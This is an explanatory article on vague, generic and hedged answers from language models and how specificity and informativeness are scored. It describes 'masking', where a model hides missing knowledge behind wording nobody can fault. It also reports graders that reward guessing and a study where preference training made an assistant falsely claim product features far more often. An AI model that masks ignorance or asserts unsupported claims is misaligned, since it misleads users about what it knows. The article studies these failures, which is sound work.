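# Vague and Generic Answers in Language Models, and Whether They Hide Missing Knowledge

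## What vague, generic, hedged and withheld answers are

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and many people use them to look up facts. Without a search tool, a model has to answer from its parameters, the numbers set during training. Here, a model "knows" a fact if it can reliably produce it from its parameters. When the fact is missing, the model usually still produces a reply. The reply may be an invention (called a hallucination), an open "I don't know", or a statement so general that hardly anything could prove it wrong. These general statements are difficult to assess because a well-informed speaker might make them too.

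### Six replies to one question

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) opens with the question "Where was Leslie Ash born?" Ash is an English actress, and the most detailed correct answer is Clapham, a district of London. In the paper's example, the model's most likely answer is "Edmonton". When the model answers several times with some randomness, it gives "Manchester", "Edmonton" and "London". The table lists six replies a model could give, some from this example and some invented for illustration.

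| Reply | True? | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Clapham" | Yes | Specific and right |
| "Edmonton" | No | Specific and wrong |
| "England" | Yes | Coarse and right |
| "In a place that shaped her early life" | Hard to dispute | Vague and generic |
| "Clapham, I think, but I'm not sure" | Yes | Specific, with a hedge |
| "I don't know" | Makes no claim about Ash | Abstention |

*Specificity* is how narrowly a claim picks out one state of affairs among the possible ones. "Clapham", a single district, is more specific than "England". *Informativeness* is how much a reader who knew only the question learns from the claim. More specific claims are usually more informative, but not always. "Earth" picks out one planet among many, yet the reader learns nothing from it if anyone could have worked it out from the question. Yona and colleagues checked a sample of their own data by hand for such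 answers. They counted an answer as trivial if someone could produce it with the name in the question blanked out, and 6% of the sample was trivial by this test. For example, one question asked which music label represents Sarah Buxton, and the answer was "a music label". Researchers have also proposed numerical measures of informativeness, which need further assumptions.

A *coarse answer* is more general than the question invites. It can be right, as "England" is here, or wrong, as "Scotland" would be. A *vague answer* makes claims so broad or indefinite that few facts could show them wrong. A birth certificate from Cardiff would refute "England", but few documents could refute "a place that shaped her early life". That reply is also a *generic answer*, one that would fit many different questions about as well as the one asked, because it could describe almost anybody's birthplace.

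An answer can be vague without being generic. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes a program for detecting evasive political answers, quotes a June 2006 exchange in which someone asked whether there was a specific target for reducing violence and was told, "Enough for the Government to succeed." This answer is specific to the question, but it is vague because it doesn't give the level of violence that would meet the target. The program misclassified it as a clear reply, which the paper attributes to the answer's assertive phrasing.

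Other writers use these words differently. Philosophers mostly call a term vague when it has borderline cases. For example, a man of 1.8 metres is a borderline case of "tall". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry also records a second sense, abnormal generality, which is closer to the one needed here. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a vague answer as one that does not settle a question. "England" is vague in that sense if the reader wanted a town, but it is coarse under the narrower definition above.

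### Why a coarser claim is safer

If Ash was born in Clapham, she was born in London, and therefore in England. The specific claim *entails* the less specific ones, meaning that they must be true if it is. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, describe this with an idea from philosophical logic. A claim commits the speaker to a set of possible worlds (complete ways things might be), and a less precise claim commits the speaker to a larger set. The worlds in which Ash was born in Clapham are a subset of those in which she was born in London, which are a subset of those in which she was born in England. The largest set contains every possible world, so it excludes nothing. Jiang and colleagues treat abstention as a commitment to that set, which makes "I don't know" the least precise answer on the same scale as "Clapham", "London" and "England".

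Probabilities follow the nesting:

P(Clapham) ≤ P(London) ≤ P(England)

Suppose the evidence gives a 30% chance that a person was born in Clapham, 30% elsewhere in London, 30% elsewhere in England and 10% anywhere else. The answer "Clapham" then has a 30% chance of being right, "London" 60% and "England" 90%. A broader answer is guaranteed to be at least as likely as a narrower one only if the narrower one entails it. Scotland is far larger than Clapham, but being born in Clapham does not entail being born in Scotland, and in this example "Scotland" has at most a 10% chance.

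A model can have a general fact, such as the year someone was born, but lack the more specific one, such as the full date. In December 2023, Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils was born, and its replies included three different dates, in March, May and August of 1958. All three dates were wrong, but the year was right.

Truth and specificity thus need separate labels. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, apply both to sentences that a model has completed. The cyclist Allan Peiper was born in the Australian state of Victoria, so "Australia" passes as true although it does not match the expected word. On the scale of specificity "Victoria" ranks above "a region in Australia", which ranks above "a place". (They call the last two "generic"; in the terms used here "a region in Australia" is coarse.)

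### Saying enough, and saying only what one has grounds for

An answer has to be informative as well as safe; otherwise the emptiest answer would always be the best one. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) proposed that people in conversation normally assume a shared purpose and expect each other to follow certain maxims. Under the maxims of *quantity*, speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more. Under the maxims of *quality*, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.

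A speaker who knows that Ash was born in Clapham can satisfy both maxims, but one who knows only the country cannot, because naming a town would break the maxim of quality and stopping at "England" would give less information than requested. Grice's example of such a clash involves two people planning a trip through France. One asks where a friend lives, and the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The speaker knows this is too vague for planning a route. The listener has no reason to think the speaker uncooperative, and so concludes that the speaker does not know the town. Grice calls a message conveyed this way an *implicature*. A coarse answer can thus reveal ignorance without any word such as "perhaps".

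The inference depends on what the listener believes about the speaker. Grice also describes a teacher whose reference for a philosophy candidate praises only the candidate's English and regular attendance. The teacher must know more, so readers don't attribute the omission to ignorance. They conclude that the teacher has a low opinion of the candidate's philosophy and would rather not write it. Grice adds that a speaker can also fall short of a maxim by openly opting out ("my lips are sealed") or by quietly violating it, which is liable to mislead.

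Someone reading a chatbot's reply is in a weaker position than Grice's travellers. The reader seldom knows how much the model knows about Leslie Ash, so they cannot easily tell whether "England" is the most specific correct answer the model could give. Srinivas and colleagues use "Gricean retreat" to mean moving from a specific claim to a more general one under uncertainty.

### Hedges and masking

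A *hedge* is a word or phrase that openly marks uncertainty, such as "probably" or "I am not sure". In *Hedging in discourse*, the philosopher van Elswyk compares "The monstera wilted" with "The monstera wilted, I think" as answers to "Which plant wilted?" Both give the same answer, but the second gives it less strongly. On van Elswyk's account, speakers who make a bare statement signal by default that they know it is true, and a hedge cancels that signal. Listeners' reactions support this, since "How do you know?" is a natural response to the bare statement but an odd one to the hedged version.

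Coarsening makes a claim less specific without making it sound less confident. "She was born in England" still presents the speaker as knowing the answer, but only to the level of a country. Jiang and colleagues see a practical advantage in this, because readers interpret "likely" or "I guess" differently, while a less precise claim can be perfectly clear. The drawback is that readers have to infer that something is missing from an unhedged general statement, as Grice's traveller did.

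One reply can contain both hedged and unhedged claims. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) gives the example of a reply that calls Barack Obama an American politician without qualification, then hedges his birth year with "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses the term "decisiveness" for how certain each assertion sounds to a reader.

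Models do not hedge reliably, so a missing hedge is weak evidence of knowledge. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong answers in its tests had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often, at 64.0%, but 40.2% of unhedged answers were also wrong.

*Masking* means giving a vague answer because knowledge is missing, without saying so. It does not require an intention to deceive. Because the definition includes a cause, a formal test for masking needs evidence of what the model knows as well as the wording of its answer. Masking is a practical concern for people who build these systems. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) proposes a method for making unsupported claims less specific, but warns that the same method could make weak systems look trustworthy "through vagueness alone".

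Research on human evasion distinguishes overt evasion, where the speaker refuses to answer, from covert evasion, where the speaker seems to answer but avoids the point. *EvasionBench* (2026), a collection of company executives' answers to financial analysts, draws on this older distinction. Masking looks like the covert kind, but the usual motive is different. An executive who evades a question often has the information and would face consequences for giving it.

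### How tests and training score an answer

A question-answering test is a list of questions with reference answers, and a grader compares each reply with the reference. SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, contains 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer on which two people agreed independently. A second language model grades a reply *correct* if it contains the whole reference answer and does not contradict it, *incorrect* if any part contradicts the reference, even with a hedge, and *not attempted* if it leaves the reference answer incomplete without contradicting it. Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions answered correctly (c), the share of attempted questions answered correctly (a), and a combined F-score, 2ca/(c + a). Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) answered 28.9% of all questions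 correctly and 44.5% of those it attempted, for an F-score of 35.0. Many other tests have only two grades, right and wrong, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that this rewards guessing, because "I don't know" earns no more than a mistake.

Under the SimpleQA rules, "Clapham, I think, but I'm not sure" is correct, because the grader's instructions permit hedging if the reply contains the full answer. "England" counts as not attempted, as does "I don't know". The instructions in *Cortex* (2026) reserve "not attempted" for refusals, admissions of ignorance and replies "too vague to make a factual claim", and list incomplete answers as incorrect, so "England" could count there as an error. Some replies are hard to grade under any rules. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had the original grader mark each reply ten times and looked for disagreement.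 The grades split on one reply to a question about how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reply gave no number and described his time there as very long.

Longer texts need another method, because a biography may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. *Factual precision* is the share of the separate claims in a text that a checker finds supported. A language model first splits the text into claims. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) illustrates this step with the sentence "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897", which contains a nationality, a profession and a date of birth. A second program, the checker, then searches Wikipedia for evidence on each claim. A claim counts as unsupported if the evidence refutes it or if the checker finds none. If the checker supported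 the nationality and the profession but not the date, the sentence would have a factual precision of two thirds. Replacing the date with "in the late 1890s" could raise that to one, but the sentence would lose some detail. In a trial on 500 hand-labelled claims, 92% of the claims the checker marked as supported were in fact supported, and it found 90% of all the supported claims.

*Preference training* adjusts a model toward answers that people, or a model of their judgments, prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better. They use these choices to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and gives higher scores to the kind of answer that people chose. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training changes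 the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score reflects what people liked, which may not be true. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that a reward model inherits the biases of the people whose choices trained it.

Researchers and critics explain vague answers from language models in four main ways. The first is that vague answers hide missing knowledge, because a model that lacks a fact can use wording that nobody can fault. The second is that a less specific answer is the right use of partial knowledge, like naming the country when one doesn't know the town. The third is that models that lack a fact typically invent a detailed one, so the characteristic sign of ignorance is false precision. The fourth is that bland answers are a style learned in training, which appears whether or not the model knows more.

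## How specificity and informativeness are measured

The four views differ on how informative models' answers are and whether this matches the models' knowledge. To test these views, researchers need to measure specificity and informativeness. Existing measures range from ratings by ordinary readers to formulas from information theory, and they can rank the same two answers differently.

### Ratings by people

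*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the *sensibleness and specificity average*, an influential early measure that Google used to compare its chatbot Meena with others. Crowd workers judged whether a reply made sense in its context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. For example, when one speaker says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but is not specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. A reply about Roger Federer is specific. The measure is the mean of the percentage of replies that make sense and the percentage that are specific.

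Scoring chatbots on sensibleness alone rewards empty replies. Adiwardana and colleagues showed this with GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowd workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot of the time. But they judged none of GenericBot's replies specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. Averaging the two scores put DialoGPT ahead, 51% to 35%.

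The specificity question tests for generic answers, as defined here. It does little to separate "England" from "Clapham" as answers to where Leslie Ash was born, because both respond to that particular question. It also relies on raters to notice errors. A factually wrong reply should fail the sensibleness question, which would also stop it from counting as specific, but a rater who has never heard of Ash has no reason to object to "Edmonton". Raters agreed less often about specificity (66% of the time) than about sensibleness (76%). Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, was 0.30 for specificity and 0.42 for sensibleness.

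TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tests models on 817 questions about common misconceptions and scores truthfulness and informativeness separately. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I don't know" and true but irrelevant remarks both pass. An answer is informative if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. A model that declined every question would score perfectly on truthfulness and zero on informativeness, so the share of answers that are both truthful and informative is the more useful figure. But each answer only passes or fails on each measure, so a correct year of birth and a correct full date of birth can receive the same marks.

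Researchers still test models on TruthfulQA's questions, but newer measures of informativeness are designed to grade how much information an answer gives, which a yes-or-no rating cannot do.

### Counting claims and ranking answers

The simplest way to grade a longer text is to count its claims. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for biographies that a model writes at a requested level of factual precision. Its introduction defines informativeness as the number of supported claims relative to the length of the text, but its metrics section defines it as the total number of claims, right or wrong. Under the second definition, a model could score higher by inventing claims. Both definitions give "Amelia Earhart was a person" as much weight as her date of birth.

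Yona and colleagues grade short answers by level of detail. Their method, GRANOLA (for "granularity of labels"), gives each question a list of correct answers from the most specific to the least, such as "Clapham", "London" and "England". A program compares the model's answer with the list and finds the most specific level, *i*, at which enough of the words match. It then computes two scores:

accuracy = 1 if the answer matches at any level, and 0 if it matches at none

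informativeness = exp(−λ(*i* − 1)), or 0 if the answer matches at none

The number λ (lambda) sets how quickly credit falls as answers become coarser. At λ = 0.5, "Clapham" scores 1, "London" 0.61 and "England" 0.37. As λ approaches zero, all three score nearly the same.

Each step down the list reduces the credit by the same proportion, however much information is lost, so the score depends on how many steps the list has. A language model wrote the lists from short descriptions in Wikidata, a public database of facts. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, it gave Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England, so the country comes third and scores 0.37 at λ = 0.5. For Alexander Ostuzhev, it gave Voronezh, Voronezh Oblast, Central Russia and Russia, so the country comes fourth and scores 0.22. Yona and colleagues also found ordering errors in 9% of the sample they checked by hand, including one list that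 put "a public university" ahead of "a public university in Utah".

GRANOLA gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score, zero, so it rewards guessing just as tests with only two grades do.

### Measuring how much a claim rules out

Information theory avoids counting steps by measuring a claim's informativeness by how improbable it was beforehand, or how many possibilities it rules out. The usual unit is the *bit*. A claim that halves the possibilities carries one bit, and one that leaves one possibility in eight carries three.

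Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, use this idea to weight the claims in a long text. They designed the method, Core, to stop models from raising their factual precision with obvious or repeated claims. It starts from a set of "bleached" claims, which are true of almost anything in the domain. For biographies these might be that the subject is a person, exists and breathes. The weight of a claim *c* is

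w(*c*) = −log P(*c* | bleached claims)

where P is the probability that *c* is true given the bleached claims. "Leslie Ash is a human being" has a weight close to zero, because anyone who knows that Ash is a person can be sure of it. "Leslie Ash was born in Clapham" has a high weight, because very few people were.

A language model trained to judge how likely one sentence makes another estimates these probabilities. It considers the bleached claims one at a time, and Core keeps the lowest resulting weight. A program then picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight, excluding any set in which one claim entails another. For example, one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins yields four nested claims, from "was a pilot" up to "was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969". If all claims had equal weight, the program could keep any of the four. With Core's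 weights, it keeps the most specific one, and the checker looks for evidence on that claim only.

A claim's weight does not depend on whether it is true, so an invented birthplace can weigh as much as the real one, and only the later check distinguishes them. The choice of bleached claims does affect the weight. For example, "She is an actress" is informative among people in general but uninformative in a collection of actresses' biographies. This can be an advantage, because users can write the list of bleached claims themselves and decide which knowledge should earn no credit.

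Goren and colleagues use counts instead of estimated probabilities. They treat a claim as a condition that some entities meet and others do not. Taking the name out of "Alan Turing was born in London" leaves the condition "born in London". Let E be the set of all entities of the same type, in this case people, and let E_c be the subset that meets the condition. The information in the claim is

I(*c*) = 1 − log|E_c| / log|E|

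where the vertical bars stand for the number of members in a set. A claim that is true of everybody scores 0, and a claim that is true of exactly one person scores 1. To get the numbers, a program translates the condition into a Wikidata query. Wikidata listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28.

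To find out how much a less specific rewrite retains, Goren and colleagues add up the scores of its distinct claims and divide by the total for the original text:

coverage = total I of the claims in the rewrite / total I of the claims in the original

If the original contained only the claim about London, changing it to England would leave a coverage of about 70%. False claims count towards these totals just as true ones do, so replacing "Edmonton" with "England" in an answer about Leslie Ash would lower the coverage even though "Edmonton" was wrong. Coverage therefore makes sense only alongside a measure of error. Goren and colleagues report it with *risk*, the share of claims that the checker does not find supported.

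The counts are rough because Wikidata is far from a complete record of people, and the formula assumes that everyone on it is equally likely to be the subject. Adding up scores also counts overlapping information twice. For example, "born in London" and "British" each receive their full score, even though someone born in London is probably British. Goren and colleagues compared their scores with web research and human judgments, and concluded that the results support using the measure in their experiments but do not make it a universal definition.

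*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* measures the breadth of a claim by the number of sampled answers it covers, as a practical substitute for the number of possible worlds the claim allows. Jiang and colleagues had a model answer each question 100 times, grouped the answers that meant the same, and wrote broader and broader claims to cover more of the groups. The number of answers covered shows how safe a claim is, judged by the model's own answers, but not how much a reader learns from it. When asked for more certainty, a model trained on such rewrites changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to give only the year 1994. When asked for still more, it wrote that Díaz was born on a day that is not a common birthdate, which excludes hardly anything.

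None of these measures takes points away for a mistake. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, add a penalty. ("Granularity" is their word for the level of specificity.) A wrong answer earns −1 however specific it is, and no answer earns 0. A correct answer at level ℓ earns

G(ℓ) = log(Ω₀ / Ω(ℓ)) / log(Ω₀ / Ω*)

where Ω₀ is the range of possibilities before the answer, Ω(ℓ) is the range that remains after it, and Ω* is the range that would remain after the most specific answer. For dates, Ellinger and Groh start from a range of 1,000 years and treat a single day as the most specific answer. By this formula a correct century earns 0.18, a correct decade 0.36, a correct year 0.54 and a correct full date 1. For places, they start from the 1,092 cities in their data and count how many remain. An answer more detailed than the reference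 counts as wrong even if it happens to be true, because the reference cannot confirm the extra detail.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the score depends on the measure. Of 1,024 people, 4 were born in a certain neighbourhood, 128 in the city around it and 512 in the country. Naming the neighbourhood narrows 1,024 people down to 4, a factor of 256, or 8 bits. Naming the city narrows them by a factor of 8, or 3 bits, and naming the country by a factor of 2, or 1 bit. Core would give the same scores if its estimated probabilities matched these shares. The measure in Goren and colleagues divides the number of bits by 10, the number needed to single out one person in 1,024, and gives 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1.

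Suppose a model has a 0.2 chance of being right if it names the neighbourhood, 0.5 if it names the city and 0.9 if it names the country. The table shows the average score for each answer. The last column uses the penalty from Ellinger and Groh, with the neighbourhood as the most specific level.

| Answer | Bits if right | Expected accuracy | Expected GRANOLA informativeness (λ = 0.5) | Expected bits | Expected score with −1 for errors |
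|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | 8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.6 | −0.60 |
| City | 3 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.5 | −0.31 |
| Country | 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The country scores highest on expected accuracy by a clear margin and on GRANOLA informativeness by a narrow one. The neighbourhood scores highest on expected bits, although that answer is wrong four times out of five. With the penalty, only the country scores better than giving no answer, and only slightly.

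The GRANOLA result also depends on λ, even though the model's knowledge stays the same. The country ranks first if λ is below about 0.59, the city if λ is between 0.59 and 0.92, and the neighbourhood if λ is higher.

Scoring answers in bits without penalising errors rewards guessing, because a wrong answer loses nothing and a specific answer scores highly when it is right. In this example, a small penalty is enough to change the ranking. A penalty of a third of a bit per error would bring the city level with the neighbourhood, and a penalty of one and a half bits would bring the country level with the city. The right penalty depends on how much a mistake matters to the reader. A wrong neighbourhood is more serious on a legal form than in a pub quiz. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that their fixed penalty does not account for these differences.

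The same divergence between accuracy and the penalized score appears in real data. Ellinger and Groh tested LFM2.5-1.2B, a small language model, on the birth and death dates of well-known people. It answered 14% of the questions correctly. When they reduced every more detailed date to its century, accuracy rose to 87%. A version they had trained to choose its own level of detail reached 56%. But on the penalized score, scaled to run from −100 to 100, the two were almost equal, at 3.4 for the centuries and 3.5 for the trained version.

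Whether a vague answer scores better than a specific one therefore depends partly on the measure. A finding that a model is "too vague" or "too specific" means little unless it states the scoring rule, including how much the rule penalizes errors.

### Scoring free text

No one has prepared lists of correct alternatives for most of the answers people read, which are not birthplaces or dates. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that needs only the text. It uses a language model that places general concepts near the centre of a mathematical space and specific ones further out, following WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of nouns. For each phrase, a program measures the distance from the centre and compares the phrase with 999 fixed reference entities. A second model, trained on the GRANOLA lists, turns these values into a score, which the program converts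 to a percentile among about 119,000 WordNet nouns. Lower scores mean more specific text. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29. Replacing the city with California raises the score to 40, and replacing it with the United States raises it to 55. "A skateboarder was born in the United States" scores 75. For longer texts, the program averages the phrase scores in each sentence and then averages the sentence scores, leaving out the highest fifth.

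Ellinger and colleagues tested Granuscore on pairs of answers. It ordered 89% of pairs correctly when both answers came from the same GRANOLA list, and 84% when they came from unrelated questions. Counting words did barely better than chance.

Granuscore measures how specifically a text names things, which is only part of how informative the text is. In an example from Ellinger and colleagues, adding "and set a new record" to "The skateboarder won the competition" tells the reader more but doesn't make the people and things in the sentence any more specific. The score also doesn't measure truth, so a fluent false statement can score as just as specific as a true one.

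Granuscore did less well on whole sentences written by language models. Ellinger and Groh cut each model's answer to its first sentence, then asked two people to compare 200 pairs of these sentences and decide which, if either, was more specific. The two agreed on 68% of the pairs, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then resolved their disagreements to produce final labels. On the 162 pairs in which they judged one sentence more specific, Granuscore alone reached a kappa of 0.26 with these labels, word count alone reached 0.38, and the two together reached 0.48. On the short GRANOLA answers, Granuscore had done better than length. The sample is small, but it suggests that Granuscore's success on lists of places and professions does not carry over to ordinary prose.

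A language model, GPT-6 Luna, was a better judge, matching the final labels on 73.5% of all 200 pairs, with a kappa of 0.62. Human agreement on the task was only moderate, so a much higher figure would be hard to interpret.

Nearly all of the recent measures use models, even those with exact formulas. A model generated the GRANOLA lists, another estimates Core's probabilities, and a third translates claims into Wikidata queries for Goren and colleagues. Errors in these steps directly affect the scores. For example, if the model assigns too low a probability to a common fact, Core will give that fact too much weight.

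### Relevance

A claim can be informative without being useful. Yona and colleagues give the example of a question about who translated the play *Neel Darpan* into English. The answer is Michael Madhusudan Dutta, and "an Indian poet" is a reasonable coarser answer. Their diagram of facts about Dutta also includes his shoe size, 44. "Someone who wears size 44 shoes" narrows the set of possible translators, perhaps considerably, but is irrelevant to what the questioner wants to know. It would still score well on a measure based only on how many candidates remain. Yona and colleagues avoid this problem by building their lists of answers from short descriptions, which tend to mention only the main facts about a person.

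Core can optionally correct for this by setting a claim's weight to zero if a language model classifies the sentence containing it as irrelevant. This removes digressions but cannot rank relevant claims by how much the reader needs them.

Another approach starts from what a good answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) pairs factual precision with *factual recall*, the extent to which an answer covers the important facts that a program has gathered from retrieved documents. A vague biography could have perfect precision and still do badly on recall. *MAVIS* (2025), a test of long answers to questions about images, uses a similar score called completeness. GPT-4.1 gives an answer 1, 0.5 or 0 for each required fact, depending on how fully the answer covers it, and a separate relevance score discourages padding. A coarse answer can get 0.5, but the score is the same whether it gives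 the decade or only the century. Recall and completeness both depend on a list of required facts, so an answer gets no credit on either for including a fact that a particular reader needed but the list leaves out.

### Advice and arguments

No measure yet works well for advice or argument. Suppose someone asks how to deal with a colleague who takes credit for their work, and a chatbot recommends open communication and self-care. Many readers would call the reply generic, but there is no obvious set of entities to count and no reference answer to compare it with.

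*ELEPHANT* (2025) compares replies with typical phrases from four kinds of stock advice: self-care, professional help, talking openly and deep breathing. A program converts the texts to lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates how similar they are. Advice from language models was consistently closer to all four kinds than advice from people was. This is a useful sign of sameness but only a rough measure of genericness, because seeing a therapist may be exactly the right advice for one person, and a reply can be generic without touching on any of the four themes.

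Other researchers ask a language model to rate vagueness directly. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) scores arguments from 1 (very vague) to 5 (extremely specific). The judge is told to consider clarity, detail and context together, so the score could fall for a precise argument that is hard to follow or rise for an empty one that gives background. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) has a model answer separately, yes or no, whether a reply contains specificity and whether it contains vagueness. A reply that is specific in one place and vague in another can therefore be marked as both, but the prompt defines neither word. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), a study of advice about personal relationships, combines word counts with labels from GPT-4o and warns that such judges can be biased. One measure is whether the advice helps the recipient choose, plan,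 carry out and evaluate a course of action. For advice, this may be closer to informativeness than any count of details.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) applies the definition of a generic answer almost literally, by checking whether an answer fits other subjects equally well. Blandfort and Pawar asked language models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and compared the predictions with measurements of 12 models on nine sets of tests. When the models were shown the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.24 with their actual behaviour, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern and 0 no relation. When the same models predicted the behaviour of capable AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.28. The models' predictions about themselves were thus descriptions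 of AI agents in general, written in the first person.

This test doesn't need a judge to decide what sounds generic, but it needs measured outcomes for every subject, which are rarely available for advice. A generic answer may also be right when the subjects hardly differ. In one of the nine sets, which measured how well models answer questions in different academic fields, only about 4% of the reliable variation was particular to the individual model. A comparable test for advice would check whether the same reply suited other people's problems just as well, but someone would still have to judge how well it suited each one.

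## The case that vague answers conceal missing knowledge

The first of the four views is that vague wording hides missing knowledge. The argument has four premises:

1. A less specific claim is at least as likely to be true as any more specific claim that entails it.
2. Most graders reward true answers and give little or no credit for information.
3. So a model that knows little gets its best score by saying little.
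4. A reader cannot tell that model's answers from those of a careful speaker with partial knowledge.

Premise 1 is a rule of probability, so it needs no evidence from language models. Vaguer claims are also more likely to be true when the speaker is well informed, so a vague answer alone is not a sign of ignorance.

Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and it is true of only some graders. It is true of factual precision, where Jiang and colleagues found that trivial or repeated claims could earn scores above 80%, but not of SimpleQA, which gives "England" the same grade as "I don't know". Many older tests mark a coarser answer wrong, so tuning a model to them would teach it to name a town rather than just a country. In preference training the grader is a reward model, and only tests of reward models can establish whether they favour vague text.

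Premise 3 follows from the first two if the grader ignores how informative an answer is. But it only describes an incentive, and the conclusion that models hide ignorance also requires that training has taught them to respond to that incentive. The evidence that it has is weak. Srinivas and colleagues found that models strongly prefer specific completions even for people they have never encountered. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a shopping assistant that had no information on whether a product had the feature a customer wanted. The assistant claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of such cases before preference training and in 84.5% afterwards.

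Ellinger and colleagues used Granuscore, on which lower scores mean more specific answers, to compare models' right and wrong answers to 16,689 questions from four tests. Wrong answers were slightly more specific, averaging 66.0 against 69.6 for correct ones. The questions may explain part of the gap, because those the models got wrong also had more specific reference answers. Replies graded "not attempted" were the most general, at 72.5. Ellinger and colleagues attribute this to abstentions, but under the SimpleQA rules they followed, that grade also includes coarse answers. We therefore can't tell from the averages how often a model that lacked the answer gave a vague one instead.

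Premise 4 is partly logical, because a single answer such as "England" looks the same whatever else the speaker knows. A reader can still ask a follow-up question or compare several answers. Liang and colleagues provide some evidence on how well readers notice empty wording. In two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants, people judged models' replies for several faults, including empty rhetoric (fluent text without substance) and weasel words such as "many experts say". Agreement between participants was barely better than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18. Some cases were clear, since an AI judge always matched the majority when at least 80% of participants agreed. But people who disagree about whether a text is empty are unlikely to be good at working out why it is.

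### Why calibration does not expose the problem

Researchers often check whether a model is *calibrated*, meaning that the claims it gives a 70% chance turn out to be true 70% of the time. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without offering any useful information.

The *Brier score* makes this visible. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The meteorologist Murphy split the score into three parts in 1973, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation:

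Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute the parts, one groups the forecasts by stated probability. Let P_k be the probability stated in group *k*, f_k the share of events in that group that happened, w_k the group's share of all forecasts, and f the share of all events that happened. Then

reliability = Σ w_k (f_k − P_k)²

resolution = Σ w_k (f_k − f)²

uncertainty = f(1 − f)

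Despite its name, reliability measures calibration error, so zero is perfect. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the events and is highest when half of them happen.

Suppose three forecasters estimate the probability that the answer is yes for the same set of yes-or-no questions, and half the answers are yes. The first always says 50%. The second says 90% for half the questions and 10% for the rest, and these probabilities exactly match how often the answer is yes in each group. The third sorts the questions into the same two groups but says 100% and 0%.

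| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Says 100% or 0% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The forecaster who always says 50% and the one who says 90% or 10% are equally well calibrated, so their Brier scores differ only in resolution. A test of calibration alone would even rank the first above the overconfident forecaster, who says 100% or 0% and whose forecasts are far more useful. Overconfidence is also easier to correct than always saying 50%. Anyone with the overconfident forecaster's record could replace 100% with 90% and 0% with 10% without learning anything more about the events. The weather-forecasting researchers Zhu and Ebert say more generally that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but cannot improve resolution.

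The full Brier score penalizes the forecaster who always says 50% because all three forecasters face the same questions. A model that chooses how specific to be in effect chooses its own questions. In the earlier example, "Clapham" had a 30% chance of being right, "London" 60% and "England" 90%. If a model answered many questions like this one and always stated those chances, its Brier score would be 0.21 for districts, 0.24 for cities and 0.09 for countries. At every level, it would have perfect calibration and zero resolution. Countries would score best only because their uncertainty is lower, which reflects how easy the claims are, not how much the model knows.

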